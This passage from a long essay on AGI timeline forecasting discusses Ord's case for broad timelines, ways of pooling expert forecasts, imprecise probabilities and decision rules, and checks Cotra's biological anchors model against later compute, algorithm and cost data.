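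The last way to repair the view is to give every unproven claim a zero chance of being true. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

His own rule, that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% chance, is harder to apply to dates. If we give 50% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to AGI by 2060, we leave no chance for the 30 years in between. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a timeline, so a forecaster has to start from something, even if it is only Davidson's count of failed years.

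Greater uncertainty around a given median makes both very early and very late dates more likely. Suppose a sceptic's median for AGI is 34 years away. If she is fairly sure of it, she might give AGI a 1% chance of arriving within nine years and a 4% chance of taking more than a century. If she keeps the median but doubles the spread, those chances rise to 13% and 18%. (Both versions use a lognormal curve, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and then 1.2 in the logarithm of the waiting time.) A sceptic who says "we really have no idea" should therefore take early arrival more seriously than one who is sure of the same late median. Likewise, the less certain an enthusiast is of a median three years away, the more probability he should give to the distant future.

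### Policies for people who disagree about the date

Narayanan and Kapoor still reject probabilities of AI risk as a basis for policy, but they have said more about how to make policy without them. In their 2025 paper, they recommend policies that people with very different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They treat open releases of AI models separately, because such releases would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

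In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides still supported independent audits, transparency rules and government monitoring of AI development, which they could do without agreeing on a date.

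The 50-year expectation is also a long-range forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to justify it too. They argue from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which spread slowly because organisations were slow to adapt. That history is good evidence about how fast firms adopt new tools, but weaker evidence about AI that can do the adapting itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the comparison on those grounds. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will eventually be so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will be irrelevant.

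Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their joint essay that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI improving itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that lists the prospects of such self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. So both sides now treat self-improvement as a crux.

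Policies that suit every forecast tend to be mild. For stronger measures, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a sliding scale in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). A measure needs more justification if it responds to harms that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists, because they will need years to build the capacity to govern it. This argument assumes only a "real possibility" of such AI within ten years. The two positions are compatible for measures that take time to build but restrict nobody, such as hiring experts. They conflict over measures that are both slow to set up and coercive, such as a licensing system, because it may be too late to start by the time there is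 enough evidence to satisfy doubters.

### What an explained estimate looks like

According to the 2024 essay, forecasters can keep publishing but should explain their process and evidence clearly, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough for them. In this practice, known as reasoning transparency, forecasters say how confident they are in their main claims, which sources they rely on most, and what would change their minds.

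People in public debate often give estimates without reasons. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone in the press asked where such claims came from. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" on television, but that remark didn't explain why. Some sceptics are just as brief. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that he puts the risk "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow".

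A critic who is told only that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone can't tell what to dispute. The estimate could come from a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within the decade and a 50% chance that it kills everyone, or from chances of 90% and 11%. Someone with long timelines might accept the first pair of numbers and find the second absurd.

Karnofsky explained his estimate much more fully. He stated probabilities for three dates, discussed the main reasons to think them too high, and listed the reports he relied on with what he took from each. When a reader raised doubts about explosive growth, he answered that on economic trends alone he would give it perhaps a 5–10% chance this century, and that evidence specific to AI was his main reason for going higher. A sceptic who thinks that evidence is worthless therefore knows roughly what probability Karnofsky would give explosive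 growth without it.

His essay names no future event that would lower his 50% for 2060. Narayanan gave no probability, but he has been more specific about what would change his mind. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People can disagree about whether any current assistant is general enough, but they know what to look for, and the period he named ends in December.

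## The view that expert disagreement calls for wide or imprecise estimates

Even if every forecaster explained their AI timeline estimate as fully as Karnofsky did, the estimates would still differ. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this disagreement is a reason for each estimate to be wide, and that most of us should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

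In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that experts on all sides have responded to the evidence. Many people who used to put AGI more than 30 years away now say 10 or 20. Erdil's median for automating remote work was 40 years away in 2023, and he has since moved it to 2045. But smart, informed people still disagree a lot, and anyone who gives a narrow range of years must think that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. That is hard to defend if those people are epistemic peers, about equally well informed and equally good at weighing evidence. Ord says that when two peers disagree, each has an even chance of seeing more clearly.

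The relevant knowledge is also spread across several fields, as Ord explains in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. AI researchers know the systems, while economists have studied many earlier waves of automation. Few people know enough about both fields to dismiss either group's views.

Ord's second argument is that forecasters who publish full distributions already make them wide. He measures width by dividing the late end of the 80% interval by the early end. By July, Kokotajlo's interval ran from nine months to 14 years, a ratio of about 19. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Ord gives an interval of about four years to more than 100, a ratio above 25. His own estimate for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an interval of 3 to 100 years, a ratio of about 33.

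A judge can use this test without having a date in mind. Amodei's statement that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly come by 2030 seems to fail it, because "almost certainly" leaves hardly any probability for the later dates that many experts expect. A forecast of 2060, give or take five years, would also fail. Kokotajlo's estimate passes despite being one of the earliest. But Ord gives no minimum ratio, saying only that Kokotajlo's interval is at the narrower end of what he would call broad.

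### How pooling widens an interval

Ord suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable estimate. The mixture averages their probabilities for each date. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, and Ord notes that their probability curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts.

Three hypothetical forecasters, Ana, Bea and Cal, have those medians and lognormal curves. Each gives a 10% chance that AI arrives in less than a third of their median time, and a 10% chance that it takes more than three times the median. Ana gives a 90% chance of arrival within 12 years, Bea gives 46% and Cal gives 8%. The mixture gives the average of these three chances, 48%.

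| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Late end ÷ early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years | 9 |
| Bea | 4.3 years | 13 years | 39 years | 9 |
| Cal | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years | 9 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2.4 years | 13 years | 67 years | 28 |
| Average of their dates | 6.3 years | 19 years | 57 years | 9 |

The mixture is about three times as wide as any individual estimate by Ord's measure. Its early end comes almost entirely from Ana, and its late end from Cal.

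The last row also gives the three experts equal weight, but averages the dates at which they reach each probability. The result is no wider than Ana's estimate. It gives less than a 2% chance of AI within three years, while the mixture gives 14%. So giving every expert equal weight doesn't necessarily produce a wide estimate.

How to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each is slightly wrong about the same situation, their errors partly cancel, and it makes sense to average their dates. If one of them probably understands the situation but we can't tell which, it makes more sense to average the probabilities they assign to each date. AI timelines look more like the second case. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will soon greatly speed up its own development, and if the answer is either yes or no, a date halfway between the two camps' predictions may be less likely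 than the date either camp predicts.

Mixing also limits how badly we can do, because the mixture gives every outcome at least a third of the probability that the best of the three forecasters gave it. Its logarithmic score, where lower is better, can therefore exceed the best forecaster's by at most the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Suppose AI arrives between three and five years from now. Ana gave that 23% and scores 1.5, while the mixture gave it 11% and scores 2.2. Someone who relied on Cal alone would score 5.1, because Cal gave it only 0.6%.

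### Whether the experts are peers

On the equal-weight view of disagreement, I should give a peer's opinion as much weight as my own. Ord's argument requires only that I give other people's opinions enough weight to rule out a narrow estimate. But both depend on who counts as a peer, and nobody has a track record of correct AGI forecasts to settle that. Under Christensen's Independence principle, I also can't stop treating someone as a peer just because I disagree with their date.

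One AI safety researcher who replied to Ord agreed that estimates should span a wide range, but said that deferring to other experts doesn't change his own much. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance in less than five. Deference makes his distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival. He could have good reasons for deferring so little. I should expect someone who disagrees with me to be closer to the truth half the time only if I know of nothing that sets us apart. If I have seen unpublished results and the other person hasn't, I may be right more often than they are, and I could have known that before hearing their estimate.

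Kelly's total-evidence view leaves more room to disagree with peers, because how well each person has assessed the original evidence also matters. This is hard to apply to timelines, because both people think they have assessed it correctly. Kelly also accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh the original evidence, so the two views have similar implications for a forecaster who disagrees with dozens of independent experts.

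### Whether they are independent

Experts on timelines talk to each other and often defer to each other. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they have more hands-on experience with the most capable systems. If we count her opinion and theirs separately, we partly count the same opinion twice.

In 2017, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked colleagues to draw their probability curves for when AGI would arrive. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five fall between 2032 and 2035. The colleagues may have influenced each other or reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

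Copying can change a pooled estimate a lot. Suppose eight of ten forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance because they all trust the same trend, and the other two, working separately, give it 5%. The average of all ten is 41%. If we count the eight as one opinion, the average falls to 20%. The range of estimates in a pool can also be too narrow if everyone makes the same mistake, because a shared mistake doesn't make them disagree.

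The researcher who replied to Ord tries to limit copying by publishing probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. If everyone published a pooled estimate, the estimates would converge, and newcomers would mistake the agreement for confirmation. A narrow estimate can therefore be a reasonable contribution to the pool even if planning a career around it would be unreasonable. Anyone judging the estimate should find out whether the forecaster meant it as a contribution to the pool or as a basis for making plans.

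### Whether a minority gets diluted

Suppose nine experts give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and one gives it 60%. The average is 15%, so the tenth expert raises it by only five percentage points. Her view has the same small effect whether she is a crank or the only one who has seen the important data. Averaging protects the estimate in the first case but loses crucial information in the second.

It would be better to find out why the tenth expert disagrees. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more useful to decision makers than consensus. They want to know whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values. If the tenth expert knows a fact that the others don't, she can tell them and they can revise their estimates. If she uses a different model, people can look for its flaws. Pooling is more useful for the disagreement that remains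 afterwards.

### What a wide estimate can hide

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, doubted how much we can learn from the long tails in the forecasts of people who expect AGI early. The AI Futures team has spent far more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, so its later dates may reflect little more than an acknowledgement that AGI could take longer. Wiblin also wasn't sure what the tails represent. A forecaster might think that AGI is technically very difficult, or that a war between the United States and China could prevent anyone from building it.

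Ord doubted that the forecasters had given much thought to wars. His larger worry was that many people forecast when we could build transformative AI, although most decisions depend on when we will build it. Kokotajlo's July estimate gave about a 90% chance by 2040, and his team assumes that nobody slows development much. Ord thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a decision not to build such AI keeps it from arriving by 2040. Combining the two figures gives a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of arrival by then, so the 80% interval would end after 2040. We would have to make this correction before pooling Kokotajlo's estimate with Ord's.

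An estimate can also be wide because its target is vague. Ord's examples of transformative AI include AI that could take over the world if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Several readers objected that these could happen years apart, and that people might argue for years over whether AI could take over. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. We could forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of remote workers, but we would still need to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. That is a good reason to keep the vague target, but some of the width of his interval may then come from uncertainty about what counts as transformative, which better evidence about AI progress wouldn't reduce.

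A very wide estimate is also hard to prove wrong. Transformative AI could arrive in 2030 or 2120 and still fall within Ord's 80% interval. His full curve commits him to more, giving about a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 50% chance by 2038, and people can score both figures later. Anyone who offers only a wide interval should also give probabilities at several dates.

Politicians may hear "we don't know" as permission to believe whatever they like. Ord compares the uncertainty to living near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others expect to stay quiet for ten years or more. A mayor can't just choose to believe the second group. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

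### The case against any single distribution

Ord's distribution is wide, but it still has a definite median. Some critics think that nobody has enough evidence to justify even that. They would instead use a set of distributions, an approach known as imprecise probability. If we treat Ana's, Bea's and Cal's distributions as such a set, the chance of AI within 12 years is somewhere from 8% to 90%, and we don't pick a number within that range.

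Davidson heard a version of this objection when he asked for comments on his model of repeated failed attempts. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, reports that academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed it. One reviewer thought Davidson's central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but objected to using a single number. It doesn't show how confident we are in it. We might give heads a 50% chance whether we are sure that a coin is fair or have no idea how biased it is. The reviewer wanted a weighted set of distributions and more allowance for factors that nobody had thought of, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first.

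A single distribution can represent the difference between the coins, though, because it also determines how we react to evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone who was certain that the coin was fair still gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. Someone who started with no idea of the bias gives it 11/12, or about 92%, by Laplace's rule. The reviewer worried that a decision maker who sees only both people's initial 50% can't tell them apart.

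*AI 2027* faced a similar objection in an online exchange about its timelines model. The critic accepted that beliefs about AGI should be probabilistic, but argued that our intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them. Forecasters get little feedback on events as unprecedented as AGI. Their successes elsewhere show that they can be precise to some degree in some fields, but it isn't clear how far that precision carries over to AGI.

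The critic also gave a rule for someone who is choosing the median for a model input and hesitating between, say, 40 and 50. If they can't find a reason to prefer either, or the reasons on each side seem equally strong, they should keep both numbers and everything in between. Someone who follows this rule can still reject some estimates. The critic thought AI was progressing fast enough to make a median of 2060 for AGI unreasonable, and trusted that judgement partly because it drew on a lot of earlier reading about timelines.

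Another participant answered that this objection would apply to a median for any unprecedented event. They added that some events are more unprecedented than others, and that forecasters have done reasonably well as their questions have become more unprecedented. The critic replied that the range should get wider as events become less familiar.

One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely and expected the disagreement to continue, but thought the model was still worth publishing. In the forecaster's view, it gave people a new framework for thinking about timelines and made the team's reasoning clearer than an estimate without numbers would have. The critic agreed about the framework, but said that a team with imprecise beliefs would be more transparent if it published an imprecise forecast.

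I think the critic is right about that last point, at least for inputs that the team can't defend to within a factor of two. The team can run its model over the whole range of such an input and show readers how far the median moves. But a set of distributions is harder to judge than a single one. If the set puts the chance of AI within 12 years anywhere from 8% to 90%, almost any outcome is compatible with it. The critic's rule also leaves each forecaster to decide which medians are unreasonable, so the edges of the set depend on the same kind of intuition that made the single median suspect.

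### A decision where the two approaches disagree

Whether we use one distribution or several can change what we should do. Davidson illustrated this in his reply to the reviewer with an example about whether to invest in AI safety.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we have five equally weighted distributions. One implies AGI is near, and the other four imply it is far away. If we combine them into a single distribution, AGI has a one-in-five chance of being near. Investing is then worth 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 on average, and not investing is worth 1. The usual rule of maximising expected utility favours not investing.

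The reviewer preferred to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what we get and the best we could have got. If we invest and AGI is far away, we get 0 when we could have had 1, so the regret is 1. If we don't invest and AGI is near, we get 1 when we could have had 3, so the regret is 2. Under this rule we should invest, because the largest possible regret is then 1 rather than 2.

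This result doesn't depend on how many distributions put AGI far away. If we drop three of the four because they copied each other, the largest regrets are still 1 and 2, but the expected value of investing rises to 1.5, so the usual rule now favours investing too. The regret rule is therefore less sensitive to copying among experts but more sensitive to which experts are included, because a single extreme distribution can decide the result.

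The reviewer's version reduces this problem by multiplying each regret by the weight of its distribution, and by changing the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose the distribution with AGI nearby has a weight of 0.4 and the others a weight of 1. The regret from not investing then counts as 0.8, less than the 1 from investing, so the rule favours not investing.

Davidson accepted that combining his distributions into one suits only some decision rules. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. To compare the rules properly, he would have had to list the possible actions and estimate the value of each for different arrival dates.

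Ord is less sympathetic to choosing plans that minimise regret. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists this among 14 common mistakes and gives the example of people who avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work obsolete. The reviewer's rule is about lost payoffs, not feelings, but Ord's objection still applies because the cautious choice in Davidson's example lowers the average payoff by 0.4.

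The two rules disagree only if the payoff from investing when AGI is near is between 2 and 5. Below 2, both favour not investing, and above 5, both favour investing. Someone who thinks that failing to prepare for AGI would be a catastrophe may believe the payoff is well above 5, in which case she can use either rule.

### When we don't need to know who is right

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to plan around. They recommend preparing for the early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

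Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of the RAND review, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Yet the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Readers can judge its planning advice on its merits, but I wouldn't count its assessment of the field as another independent expert opinion.

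Planners who use scenarios still need some probabilities. The review tells them to choose scenarios that are plausible and consequential, and "plausible" implies some minimum probability. A government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. But these decisions often need much less precision than forecasting a date does.

Sometimes all serious forecasters would recommend the same choice. Suppose a researcher can either do a quick project that has an immediate benefit or write a book that takes five years to have any effect and is useless if AI arrives first. Ana gives a 60% chance of arrival within five years, Bea gives 13% and Cal gives 1%. Suppose also that the book would do three times as much good as the quick project if AI does not arrive first. Its expected value is then 1.2 quick projects by Ana's estimate, 2.6 by Bea's and almost 3 by Cal's, so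 all three would recommend the book. If it would do only twice as much good, Ana's figure drops to 0.8. She would then recommend the quick project while the others still recommended the book, and the researcher would have to decide how much to trust Ana.

A project's impact can also depend on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of an arrival date from a strategy's leverage, which is its expected impact if AI arrives then. The researcher who replied to Ord accepted broad timelines but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. He argued that early scenarios are riskier and get too little attention, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes later. He and Ord could therefore agree on the distribution and still give different career advice.

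A group can also divide its effort among several possible arrival dates. Ord wants some people to prepare for early arrival while others build institutions or research fields that take a decade to produce results. An individual can then specialise without being certain about timelines, provided that others prepare for the other dates.

Other decisions can wait for evidence. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments respond to job losses as they appear in the labour market, without first agreeing on a date for AGI. Waiting is a poor option for anything that takes years to build. Disagreement about dates matters most when a choice is hard to reverse, can't be divided or delayed, and looks good on some experts' estimates but bad on others'.

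## Whether conservative and optimistic bounds have held

A planner who prepares for a wide range of dates has to choose the earliest and latest ones. The best-known bounds on AI timelines come from Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive based on when developers will be able to afford the computation to train it. She published the model in 2020, so we can now compare several of its inputs with what has happened since, although transformative AI has not yet arrived.

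In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a model like this can't bound the date on either side, because nobody has to build AI the way the model assumes. His first example is Hans Moravec, who projected in a 1988 book that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec based this on when a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power, which Yudkowsky thinks told him little about when anyone would know what to run on it. Similarly, a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

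Yudkowsky thought Cotra's estimate of the computation needed could be too low, because the method she described might never produce human-level intelligence. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He thought her estimate could also be much too high, because researchers might find a method that uses computation in a completely different way.

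Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model gives a "soft upper bound" on the date. By the time developers can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably have succeeded with it or with something cheaper. A new method would bring the date forward without breaking the bound. He said he would even take the 20-watt comparison seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks AI has progressed something like this as it used more computation.

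He claimed much less about early dates. He wrote that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the model gives them no reason to change their mind. He argued against short timelines mostly on the grounds that he hadn't seen strong arguments for them and that the burden of proof was on the people who held them. So his decision not to go above 50% for 2036 wasn't based on the model.

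### What would count as failure

Neither of them set out a test in advance, but their positions imply different verdicts on the same outcomes.

| What happens | Karnofsky's upper bound on the date | Yudkowsky's objection to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives by 2030 through deep learning | Holds | Holds: he allowed for this, and said the model would still have been wrong |
| AI arrives by 2040 through a method nobody foresaw | Holds | Holds, and looks prescient |
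| AI arrives in the 2050s through deep learning, at about the cost Cotra estimated | Holds | Fails |
| Decades after the computation becomes affordable, there is still no AI | Fails | Holds |

Many forecasters now think the outcome in the first row is the most likely, but it wouldn't settle the argument. Karnofsky could point out that he had allowed for AI arriving before his upper bound, while Yudkowsky could say that a model with a median around 2050 had misled everyone who planned by it.

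Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters have a habit of putting AI about 30 years away, as Cotra's median did in 2020. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fit the pattern so neatly, and his own median was 40 years away. He added that if AI does arrive by about 2060, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for the last few decades. Moravec's forecast would then look impressive next to the usual view in 1988 that the subject wasn't worth thinking about. Resembling earlier forecasts counts against a forecast only if the earlier ones were bad, and we don't know that yet.

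### How fast the inputs grew

We can check the model's inputs before AGI arrives. The main one is growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model with data and projections from Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

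Faster algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 raises the forecast growth rate from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year, which closes about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from smaller errors, including not accounting for companies training each model for longer.

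GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander says AGI in Cotra's model would take about 10¹² times as many. At a constant growth factor of g per year, closing that gap would take 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Year reached, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Davidson's model, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times (Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
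| 8.3 times (the same, with only algorithms corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times (Epoch's figures, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times (Epoch's figures, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander and Crox give different figures for the original forecast, 3.6 and 2.5, so the size of the error is uncertain. Correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by at least ten years with either figure. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.

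Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in Crox's account, the new growth rates moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². He did this because he thought AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had assumed. Crox calls this second change more debatable than the first, and says the share of tasks is hard to establish from data. So we have good evidence that effective compute grew faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, but much weaker evidence about how much AGI needs.

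### How the algorithm estimate went wrong

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained successive image classifiers until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, and found that the computation required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to about 30% because researchers could work directly on improving a narrow benchmark, while progress towards transformative AI would have to come indirectly and might require solving several problems at once.

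Cotra's argument was plausible, but it led her to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. It is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Kokotajlo had objected to Cotra's adjustment for a different reason, arguing that measuring efficiency on old benchmarks misses the new abilities that algorithms make possible.

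Most of the error, however, came from relying on one paper about one task, not from the adjustment. If she had used 70% unchanged, effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 4.7 a year, and growth by a factor of 10¹² would have taken 18 years instead of 22. With the tripling that Epoch found, it takes 13 years.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on the part of her model that covered algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about Cotra's assumption that computer chips would keep improving indefinitely, which has mattered little so far. He mentioned algorithms only briefly.

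Other inputs that people ridiculed turned out to matter little. Alexander says the forecast barely changes if we remove the more exotic anchors, such as all the computation in evolutionary history, and keep only the one based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. The very high and very low anchors had roughly cancelled each other out.

Alexander also finds that AI progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. Companies have improved AI mostly by using more computation and better algorithms, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The main surprise was a speedup around 2024, when developers began letting models compute much more while answering a question. Alexander doesn't think this is the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone defending Yudkowsky could reply that his prediction was about the exact GPT design and training methods of 2021, both of which developers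 have since changed. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would work quickly or people would find something better. Alexander thinks that reasoning was basically right.

### Why the forecast gave early dates so little chance

In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the same blog, Alexander reported Cotra's forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as the date Alexander now considers the typical median, even though its range looks wide and cautious.

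Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a reason two years after the report came out. Cotra had used a very wide distribution for how much computation AI would need, but single values for how quickly computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Her curve therefore allowed for error in her estimate of the requirement, but not in her estimate of how fast developers were approaching it.

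A simplified model shows how much the growth rate of effective compute can matter. Suppose the computation needed follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred twelve orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, with a standard deviation of five orders. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it rises 5.6 orders by 2030 and has about a 10% chance of being enough. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it rises 10.3 orders and the chance is 37%.

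A forecaster in 2020 couldn't have known which rate was right, but she could have given the faster one some weight. If she had given it a one-in-five chance, her probability for 2030 would have been 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 37%, or about 15%. With equal chances, it would have been 23%, and her median would have moved from 2042 to 2035.

Cotra published conservative and aggressive settings, along with a tool for changing the inputs. Those settings help a reader who already suspects that one input is wrong. But people mostly quote the best-guess curve, and a reader can't tell from it that an important uncertainty is missing.

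### Defenders of estimates outside Karnofsky's range

Karnofsky set 50% as his upper limit for the chance of arrival by 2036, but higher estimates now have serious defenders. The AI Futures forecasters, who assume no deliberate slowdown, give at least a 35% chance of arrival before 2028, and Alexander's median is 2034. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander guesses that it is earlier now.

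Some people already made such estimates at the time. Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky mentions several who had read the same report and concluded that the median was at most 15 years away, which would have put their probability for 2036 at or above the top of his range. He knew that informed people held these views but still found it hard to see how they reached them.

None of this proves the early estimates right. The AI Futures team is also making a forecast, which could be wrong for the same reason as any other forecast based on recent trends. Even if AI arrives in 2032, that wouldn't refute Karnofsky's limit of 50%, which he set on the evidence available when he wrote. If AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave that an 80% chance back then only because they were excited about GPT-3 will have made a lucky guess.

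We can already check some of the reasons behind these forecasts, though. Hobbhahn argued in 2022 that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, and the data support him. Anyone who had early timelines for that reason was right about algorithmic progress, whether or not AGI arrives by 2036.

### What the largest training runs would cost

In the summer of 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk predicted some of the same inputs as Cotra. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later compared their predictions with hers. Cotra had expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and her conservative figure was $300 million. The participants' figures were much lower, even the aggressive ones, which used the median participant's 95th percentile.

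| | Most expensive training run by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tournament participants, aggressive end | About $70 million |
| Cotra, conservative | $300 million |
| Cotra, best guess | $1 billion |
| GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's later estimate | About $400 million |

If GPT-4.5 was among the most expensive runs of its time, Cotra's conservative figure held, and her best guess was more than double the actual cost. The actual cost was nearly six times the participants' aggressive figure. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which was already more than the participants had predicted for 2024. At the aggressive end of their forecast, spending would then have taken more than six years to double.

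The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and before the public knew much about GPT-4. But they had two more years of information than Cotra, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Cotra reached a figure far above anything companies were then known to spend by asking what a company would pay if it thought it was close to building transformative AI.

The researcher expected Cotra to be closer on spending and computer prices, and the participants to be closer on how fast algorithms would improve. Using the participants' figures for all three of these measurable inputs, while keeping Cotra's distribution for the computation needed, would have moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. A critic of the comparison changed only the computation needed, the one input that nobody can measure. With a distribution he considered reasonable, he got a median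 of about 2030.

### An upper bound made by multiplication

Cotra's forecast now looks too cautious to many people. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued for a far more sceptical one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They listed ten events that must all happen for transformative AGI to exist by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

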